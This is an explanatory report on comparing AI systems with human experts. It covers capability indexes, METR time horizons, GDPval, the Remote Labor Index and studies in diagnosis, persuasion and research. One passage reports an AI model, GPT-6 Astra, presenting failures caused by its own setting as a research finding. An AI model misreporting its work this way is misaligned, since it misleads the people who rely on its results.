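In the ECI, the size of the gap between two models depends on the link function, the curve that relates capability to benchmark score. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 99% on one benchmark. The table compares Epoch's logistic curve with another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution. Each curve has its own units, so only the size of the second year's gain relative to the first can be compared.

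| Link function | Gain from 50% to 90% | Gain from 90% to 99% | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 units | 2.40 units | 9% faster |
| Normal | 1.28 units | 1.04 units | 18% slower |

The scores are identical, but progress speeds up on one scale and slows down on the other. Both curves can fit benchmark data about equally well, so the data often aren't enough to tell which is right.

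This has less effect on the full index than the example suggests. Another S-shaped curve would change the gaps between particular models but leave the broad trend much the same. Even a plain ranking of the models correlates at about 0.97 with their ECI scores. That is only partly reassuring, because a ranking measures pace poorly. A company could make progress look ten times faster in a ranking by splitting one big improvement into ten small releases.

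The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape is harder to defend. The equation can only shift or stretch the curve. On a real benchmark, the last tenth of the questions may be far harder than the others, or may have wrong answers in the key. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

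Researchers could instead collect benchmarks that all have the same slope. An extra point of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, as an extra Elo point does for the odds of winning against any opponent. The result would be a scale of success at benchmark questions, but not of mathematical or programming ability, since doubling the odds of answering exam questions correctly doesn't make anyone twice as good at mathematics.

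### Do the tests change along with the models?

Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Since 2024, many have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding these benchmarks to an index shifts the meaning of "general capability" towards what the newest models do best. Part of the acceleration in the ECI could therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

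Some of the data fit this explanation. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. The ECI equation is meant to correct for steeper slopes, but it does so only if the curves have the right shape. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. But Epoch's explanation that companies hadn't trained models for WeirdML's conditions fits that result equally well.

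To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a fixed, varied set of tests with a range of difficulty wide enough to measure both the weakest and the strongest models. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study was the shortage of benchmarks covering a long enough range of model releases.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness as independent evidence of acceleration. METR's test combines a group of very short software tasks with a group of longer ones. The apparent acceleration in 2024 began when models had completed about a quarter of the tasks, roughly where the short group ends. If scores on the longer tasks rise more sharply as models improve, steady progress would look faster from that point on.

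An odd result supports the suspicion that one curve doesn't fit both groups. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%, even though its performance has improved. The perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

None of this rules out a real acceleration. Reasoning models were a major change in how companies build AI, and they probably made some difference. But the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon all relied on newer reasoning tests at about the same time, so they are not three independent confirmations.

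### Is exponential growth in time horizon a matter of labelling?

The ECI has risen roughly in straight lines, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Much of the difference comes from the units. METR's curve for the chance of success is

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

where *h* is the model's time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for the task. This is the ECI equation with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. METR gives every model the same tasks, so log *h* follows the share of tasks completed closely, and each extra six percentage points roughly doubles the time horizon. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in hours.

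The size of the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 depends on the scale used. Their estimated time horizons are 293 and 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which adds up to 293 minutes. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the two models at 150 and 155, and that 5-point gain is a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

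The exponential growth is still an empirical finding, since METR could have found that better models gained a fixed number of minutes each year. Hours also matter in themselves, because employers pay for them and because an AI that can complete a week's project has uses that an AI limited to ten-minute tasks doesn't, however many of those tasks it completes.

Sceptics reply that human working time also grows exponentially with difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question in a second, while a child has to work it out. On a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics, the same adult might need weeks with a textbook, while a doctoral student might need an hour. METR's own engineers finished some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as outside professionals, but few people would call them ten times better programmers. On this view,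 each doubling of task length is a fixed step in ability, for people as well as for AI.

Exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is therefore well supported, and exponential growth in AI capability doesn't follow from it.

### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Suppose someone rescales every score on a test with a rule that always turns a higher score into a higher number. Such a rule can stretch some gaps and shrink others, but it can't change the order. If *f* is the rule, *A* the AI's score and *M* the median expert's, then

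f(A) > f(M) if and only if A > M

If AI scores above the median expert on this test on one such scale, it therefore does so on all of them, and the date when it first did so is also the same. This also holds for the claim that AI beats a randomly chosen expert more than half the time.

Whether an AI beats the experts' average, however, can depend on the scale. The nine experts in the earlier example had a mean score of 62.3, so an AI with a score of 61 fell short. If we take the logarithm of every score, average the results and convert back, the experts' average is 60.0, and the AI beats it. The median is 60 either way, which is another reason to use the median expert for a threshold.

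Measured rates of progress and projected dates both depend on the scale. Suppose an AI scored 60% a year ago and 80% today, and the best expert scores 95%. If the percentage keeps rising at the same speed, the AI will catch up in nine months. If the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly keeps rising at the same speed, as item response theory would suggest, it will take nineteen months. The scale doesn't affect when the AI actually catches up, but a forecaster has to choose one before that date is known.

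A ranking is secure only on a fixed test. An index combines many tests, and a different mix can reverse the ranking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics and software, which keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index but estimate each model's capability from its results in one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software, by 164 to 167. If the ranking of two language models can depend on the mix of tests, the ranking of a person and a language model is even more likely to.

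### Putting people on the scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to an early version of Epoch's scale. It treated each group of people like another AI model, using scores from published studies. "Average humans" were mostly online workers, and "skilled generalists" were educated people outside their own field, such as physicists answering chemistry questions. "Domain experts" worked in the field of the test, and "top performers" had exceptional scores. The Lab also included committees of experts.

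| Group | Capability on the early scale | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet passed |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The 95% interval for when AI would pass top performers ran from May 2027 to March 2028. The Lab warned that reaching the expert level on these tests doesn't mean a model can replace experts at work.

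The order in the table depends on which tests the Lab included, even though the table looks like the single graph of crossovers that a scale was supposed to provide. The Lab had removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple reasoning that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When it put them back, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

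The cause was a gap in the data. Researchers give common-sense puzzles to online workers and hard science questions to people with PhDs, and they rarely test both groups on the same questions. The scale defines difficulty by what AI models get wrong, so the puzzles counted as hard, and solving them raised average humans' scores a lot. The experts had no chance to raise their scores the same way. When the Lab added its own guesses for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans.

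Removing the awkward tests produces a sensible order, but it also removes the tests on which people were strongest. The resulting dates apply to technical exam questions, not to general ability. Even on those questions, most groups had only two to four human scores. On a hard set of mathematics problems, one computer science student, who scored 40%, represented all skilled generalists, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represented the top performers. The expert group's scores included both of the competing averages for GPQA Diamond.

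### Four scales instead of one

A single scale can't describe test-takers with opposite strengths, because it gives each test one difficulty score for everyone. Three volunteers got almost everything right on VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball in a picture will roll, while skilled people working outside their field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models have done well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on VPCT.

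The Lab's next version, from September 2026, therefore gave every model and human group four abilities. In the expected score

P = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

each *θ* is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each *a* is the weight that the benchmark gives to that ability. The difficulty is *d*, and *g* is the score from guessing. The abilities are added together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

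The researchers chose a name for each ability after seeing which benchmarks depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI compared with people | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average humans, below experts | Passes domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA and tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human group | Already passed |
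| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | Level with skilled generalists | Passes committees of experts in mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Tests from before the current models | Below people, but based on old models | None |

The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than a one-ability version did. This is good evidence that one number leaves out something important, but where people fall on each scale is much less certain.

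Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, many sets of abilities explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. They also nudged the calculation towards rating each new model above its predecessor, unless the scores indicated otherwise.

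Both assumptions are reasonable, but they limit what the results can show. The first rules out in advance the old anomaly of average humans ranking above experts. The second builds some progress into the estimates for any model with few scores.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently on the scale from the other six. The table shows the results from the six. In the other four, AI was still below average humans on fluid intelligence and was about to pass every human group on agentic capabilities. Both placements fitted the scores equally well, so the six-to-four split doesn't justify 60% confidence in the results shown.

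The disagreement about agentic capabilities is understandable, because the researchers had no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define this ability: GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro. They inferred where people would fall from other tests, such as one in which students used unfamiliar software, and from the required order of the groups. A claim that AI will pass committees of experts in mid-2027 therefore rests on almost no measurements of expert performance.

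The science result is based on more data, and AI's current lead is large. On the chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. But the analysis also puts the models of 2023 above every human group on this ability. GPT-4 scored far below the experts on GPQA Diamond that year, and the Lab's own single scale had shown AI passing experts in 2025. The ability seems to reflect how much a test-taker knows across many fields, which gives a language model an advantage over any one specialist.

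### What one curve can say about a crossover

A capability curve is most useful for a crossover when it leads back to a particular test. Solving the ECI equation for capability gives

C = D + ln(P / (1 − P)) / α

If *P* is a human score, *C* is the ECI at which a model should match it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists ARC-AGI scores of 77% for online workers and 98% for a group of science and engineering graduates. With the difficulty and slope given earlier, a model should match the online workers at an ECI of about 151 and the graduates at about 164. Epoch's trend for the leading models reached those levels in September 2025 and at the end of July 2026.

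These dates are estimates from two fitted curves, and the later one depends heavily on the graduates' exact score. The trend would have reached their level in early June 2026 if they had scored 97%, and in late October if they had scored 99%. This two-point difference moves the date by more than four months because the curve is almost flat near 100%. The estimate is good enough for researchers to decide roughly when to start comparing new models with people on that test.

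The same calculation doesn't work for "the median expert" in general, because there is no single benchmark difficulty or human score to put into it. A record ECI isn't enough to show that a model outperforms the median expert, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

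## What do comparisons on professional work show?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI's work with a professional's work on the same assignment, whereas most of the benchmarks behind a capability index are exam questions, puzzles or coding problems. Graders judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be at least as good as the professional's 71% of the time on GDPval, but on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

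### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

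Professionals from each occupation then wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a possible client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They also needed to have a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility, and to pass an interview and a quiz.

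For the published results, OpenAI used a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. The AI receives the request and files and produces a version of the work. Another expert from the same occupation then sees the AI's version and the professional's without labels, and ranks them or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

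The labels were hidden, but the style of the work sometimes revealed its origin. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues don't know how often graders guessed, or whether guessing helped or hurt the AI.

Graders also disagreed with one another in 29% of cases. Suppose we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently picks the better piece of work with the same probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 71% agreement implies that *q* is about 82%. An AI that did better than the professional on every task would therefore win only about 82% of its comparisons. Such errors pull results towards 50% and make a lead or a shortfall look smaller than it is.

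### From 47.6% to 74%

In September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. The professionals won the other 52.4%, so the model was behind regardless of how many of the 47.6% were ties.

The leading models had passed the professionals within five months. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives separate figures for wins and ties in February 2026.

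| Model | AI wins | Ties | Professional wins | Wins plus ties | Score if a tie counts as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 67% |

With ties counted as half, GPT-5.2 is 10.5 points above the parity line rather than 21. That is still too large a lead to be luck, since even with one comparison for each of 220 independent tasks, the margin of error would be just under six points.

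GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over the other model is also much smaller on wins plus ties (three points) than on wins alone (ten points). Epoch AI's charts of GDPval results show the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as an option. Brand and Burnham prefer wins plus ties because the professional's work may leave little room for improvement on some tasks.

The crossover on these tasks therefore came between September 2025 and February 2026. The benchmark slightly favours later models because about 5% of its tasks are written from a point in time that has since passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web in 2026 can look up what happened, while the professional may have had to work without knowing.

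### Occupations and file formats

A single score for 44 occupations can hide large differences between them, and the public tasks are too few to measure those differences well. With five tasks in an occupation and nine comparisons per task, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% ranges from about 15 points if the comparisons are completely independent to about 44 points if all nine on a task always give the same result. With one comparison on each of an occupation's 30 tasks in the full set, the margin would still be 18 points. So an AI could win 60% of the comparisons in one occupation and still be worse than the professionals in it.

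Differences between file types are easier to see because the same types appear in many occupations. GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on text-only tasks, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute Claude's advantage to layout and appearance, and found GPT-5 more accurate. They caution that text-only tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks, so file type may not explain the difference.

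Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions, and Gemini and Grok sometimes left out promised files. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had serious formatting errors.

Some of these faults were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its files as images before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, and the share of slide decks with serious errors fell to 64%. The prompt and changes to the software around the model, which included choosing the best of four attempts, together improved GPT-5's results. The prompt alone added five percentage points to its win rate. A gain of that size could determine whether a model close to parity appears to have passed the professionals.

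### Ratings with no human on the scale

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most newer models are rated on a different version of the test, GDPval-AA. This version, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with one another. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* converts the results into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads at 1866, and Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are about ten points behind, well within the margin of error.

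By the Elo formula, a 266-point lead means that Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but it doesn't show how either model would do against a person. If Artificial Analysis added 500 points to every rating, the predictions would all stay the same, and the median professional could be anywhere on the scale. Brand and Burnham noted in February that GDPval-AA did not use the professionals' work at all. In version 2.1, the entry with the fixed rating is still a model, and the top 15 entries are all models.

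To find where models overtake people on an Elo scale, we need at least one comparison between a person and a model on that scale. GPT-5.2's score of 60.5% against the professionals equals a lead of 74 Elo points. If its GDPval-AA rating were, hypothetically, 1500, we could place the professionals at about 1426 and see which models rate above them. But GDPval-AA and the test against professionals use different software to run the models and different methods to judge them. In the version of GDPval-AA that Brand and Burnham describe, the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro.

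AI judges can be badly wrong about how models compare with people. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate the grading of the Remote Labor Index. The researchers tuned an AI judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order. A ranking like GDPval-AA can therefore be useful even if its judge overrates AI work, but adding the professionals' work to the ranking wouldn't reliably show when AI overtakes them without human graders.

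### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. It starts from the job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and excludes physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and anything graders couldn't inspect in a web browser. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 per past project, which included the client's brief, the files supplied and the finished work.

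The researchers collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240 after review. These cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and give it one of three ratings. The lowest is for work a reasonable client would refuse, the middle is for work the client would accept and that is as good as the freelancer's, and the highest is for work better than the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get one of the top two ratings, so it also measures wins plus ties.

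Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on the projects that at least one grader passed would be a better check, but outsiders can't easily measure it because 230 of the 240 projects are private to keep them out of AI training data. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

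| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July, and the Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%. The 0.3-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is between four and five points. All these models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

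The 13-point rise in nine months means that the odds of success improved about sevenfold. The same improvement in odds would take an AI that started at 50% to 88%. AI's results on the index are still on the early part of the S-shaped curve seen in chess.

Some of the gain came from a better test setup. At launch, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Extra time and software alone don't seem to have been enough, because Claude Opus 4.5 had much more of both than the launch models did and scored only 4%. Running an older model in the July setup would show how much of the rise is due to the newer models.

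Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, three times the limit for the other two models in the July update, because it costs more to run. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including the failed attempts. That is more than the average freelancer charged, and it excludes the cost of checking which attempts were acceptable.

### Why can one model score 71% and 2.5%?

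Project length alone doesn't explain the gap between the Remote Labor Index, where projects average 29 hours, and GDPval, where they average seven. Even on METR's curve, where success falls steeply with task length, a 71% success rate would fall only to about 56% over that range. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer, and in the MIT study they barely fell. With at most 38 successes per model, the Center's data can't rule out a moderate decline, but they do rule out one steep enough to explain the gap.

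The kind of work matters far more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index's projects lean towards video, music and 3D design, where AI is weak, because its graders had to be able to see or hear the results. The index also excluded back-end programming (code for the parts of a website or app that users don't see), although programming is one of AI's strengths.

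One project was to redesign a client's engagement ring around a different stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The time a job takes a person is a poor predictor of these failures. Current AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could transcribe quickly.

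Part of the AI's low score may reflect the software available to it. Freelancers could use their usual tools, but the models worked on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD.

The two benchmarks also treat flaws differently. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two documents, so a clear layout can make up for a weak paragraph. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work must also be acceptable to a client, so a bathroom with the wrong dimensions fails however good the pictures look. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI encourages its graders to think like a paying customer.

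The choice of comparison worker should, if anything, favour AI more on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The Index's freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, a little over a year of full-time work, although many may have had experience elsewhere. GDPval's professionals had 14 years of experience. But the Index's selection of projects favours the humans, because the researchers kept only finished work that met the brief. The data include no jobs that a freelancer abandoned or a client rejected.

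Missing context explains little of the gap, because both benchmarks give the AI everything it needs in the brief and the files. It explains more of the difference between either benchmark and an ordinary job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the request omitted some background. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, puts the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and projects. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only two hours on average, but in February 2026 the best model scored 30%. Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the unrelated files are only part of the reason for the low score.

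### Can AI do Epoch's own work?

Epoch AI has tested models with more of the context an employee would have. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would. It attempted each task once, without help.

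Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work still needed revision or would have been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who missed the mistake would have published a false result, even if the work met most of the other requirements.

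None of the six models in Hong's November test, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard either. This is evidence that a high GDPval score doesn't prove AI can do a whole job. But a perfect score on Epoch's list of requirements is a target that a new employee's first draft might also miss. To establish a human baseline, several researchers would have to do the same tasks with the same background and a single attempt.

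The choice of tasks also makes AI look less capable. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove every task AI masters, AI will always fall short on those that remain. The full record, including the removed task, is a better guide to how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### Which comes closer to the median professional?

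GDPval comes closer than the MIT study to comparing AI with the median expert. The MIT study's raters had no human work to compare with AI's, while GDPval's graders compare the two and come from the same occupation as the person whose work they judge. GDPval also covers more occupations and reports wins and ties separately, which shows which side is ahead. In this version of the random-expert test, AI's work beats that of a professional from OpenAI's pool more than half the time across the 220 tasks.

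OpenAI's pool of professionals is probably stronger than the profession as a whole, because it excludes people in their first four years of work and favours those who have been promoted. An AI that beats these professionals more than half the time would probably beat the median practitioner even more often, at least on tasks that come with full instructions and need no conversation with a client or colleague. However, the professionals have an advantage because they wrote the requests and knew exactly what they wanted.

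The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of whether a client could hand over a whole project to AI. Its results are harder to compare with the median freelancer, because nobody knows how often a second freelancer would match the first. The automation rate includes ties, so an AI equal to the median freelancer could score anywhere from 50% to 100%. The 15.8% rate is well below that range, but if the rate were 60%, we couldn't tell whether AI had passed the median freelancer.

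Both benchmarks have only one person's work for each task, so they can't show how the median professional performs. If a grader prefers the AI's quote for medical equipment, the AI has beaten one account manager, who may have been among the best in the field or may have done worse than usual. To find the median, researchers would need several practitioners to attempt each task, including beginners and people whose work clients sometimes reject, and would have to grade their work against each other's by the same rules. Hiring one more freelancer for every project in the Remote Labor Index would cost about $144,000 at the original prices. That would give the first estimate of how a typical freelancer scores on the test, but finding the median would take several more freelancers per project.

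## In which fields has AI passed the experts tested?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with one professional's work on each task. In four other fields, researchers have tested AI against groups of people, and in 2026 AI matched or outperformed them in all four.

| Field | People in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Generalist doctors working alone | AI was right in 83% of very hard cases and 80% of more typical emergency cases, and the doctors in 36% and 47% |
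| Persuasion | Debate champions and professional canvassers | AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations |
| AI research | The best of at least two experts on each task | AI needed less than half as much computing time |
| Forecasting | A team of ten professionals, and everyone who entered an open contest | AI tied with the team and took the top two places in the contest |

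These people are experts in very different senses. The doctors had to diagnose rare diseases that they would normally refer to someone else, while the professional forecasters had strong records in the very task they were tested on. Beating a group shows that AI has passed the median specialist only if that group does the specialist's job at least as well as the median specialist does.

### Doctors outside their specialty

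Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors working through a case together. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI looks at all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead chooses what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the results come in.

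*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes the benchmark Microsoft built for this kind of diagnosis. Each case starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the answer. The AI or doctor then asks questions and orders tests, and a "gatekeeper" program with the full case record replies. If the record includes a test's result, the gatekeeper gives it; otherwise it makes up a realistic one. A judge program scores the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

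The hard cases are 304 Massachusetts General Hospital case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors who could use textbooks and online references got 36% of them right, and doctors without references got 22%. MAI-DxO's 83% has a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the gap.

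These scores are averages, but the median doctor with references must also have scored below MAI-DxO. If half of that group had scored 83% or more, the group's average would have been at least 41.5%, and it was lower. The emergency cases are less certain because the doctors averaged 47%. Half of them could have matched MAI-DxO's 80%, but only if the other half averaged 14%, which is unlikely.

An earlier version of the study, from 2025, drew more criticism. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 21 doctors in that version, who averaged 20%, could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The new study addresses part of this objection. References raised the doctors' scores by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and doctors without references. But the doctors still worked alone, and these are the cases for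 which a hospital doctor would be most likely to ask for help.

Another worry is that the models inside MAI-DxO were trained on the published cases. The emergency cases are a useful check because they come from hospital records that only approved researchers can download, and MAI-DxO scored almost as well on them. It also didn't need to order every possible test, since a version designed to save money still got 81% of the hard cases right.

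Margondai and colleagues also give less weight to results from companies that test their own products, as Microsoft did here. Microsoft has published the code, so others can repeat the test if they get access to the cases. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in *Science* in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 also outperformed doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

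The MAI-DxO study supports the claim that AI, given a written case and a way to ask for more information, finds the right diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone. It doesn't show that AI has passed the median specialist, and it tested no specialist teams. A patient with a rare blood disorder would normally end up with a haematologist, who sees such disorders regularly, and even for the emergency cases, the median specialist would be an emergency doctor. Specialists can do much better than the average for a wider field, as one of the chemists in *ChemExplain* did on questions from his own speciality.

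For a patient who can't get to a specialist, though, the generalist is the right comparison, and the result is impressive. It doesn't cover the rest of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and choosing a treatment. EconoTimes notes that the simulation can't show whether patients would be healthier.

### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI against people who persuade others competitively or for a living. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, neither of which sold the AI. It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

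The champions may be easier to beat than they seem, because the test only partly measures their debating skill. Competitive debaters learn to convince judges, who listen to both sides and score the arguments by agreed rules. The test involves changing the minds of people who already have an opinion and can stop listening. If champions are also among the best at this, an AI that beats them is well above the median persuader, but if debating skill carries over poorly, they may be no better than a good salesperson.

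The canvassers are a better guide to the median specialist because asking strangers for support or money is their job. Their average result was only a little over a third of the AI's. If half of them had been as effective as the AI, the average would have been at least half of the AI's result, even if the others had raised nothing extra. So AI passed the median canvasser in the group, unless some canvassers put people off giving.

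Whether AI passed the median canvasser in the profession depends on how typical the canvassers tested were. The result also applies only to conversations that an AI can have. AI can't see what a canvasser sees on a doorstep, such as a child's bicycle in the hall or signs that someone is in a hurry.

Donations are a good measure of persuasion because donors give up money, whereas people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds just to be polite. But neither donations nor reported changes of opinion measure honesty. A persuader who exaggerates what a charity achieves may raise more than one who describes it accurately, and most charities would not consider the exaggerator better at the job.

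### The best expert on each research task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested "experimental taste", the part of research judgement used to decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. It matters in AI research because experiments use a lot of expensive computing time, and a researcher with good judgement wastes less of it.

The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist harmful prompts. The human or AI being tested only describes experiments. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back, so programming skill gives no advantage. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful chip for training AI.

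Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to their task, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

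To compare an AI with this baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever side did worse and look up how long each side needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ AI's computing time

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach their final score and the AI reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the AI's final score is lower than the expert's, the multiplier compares how long each took to reach the AI's score. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert matched o1's final score after about three of the 40 hours.

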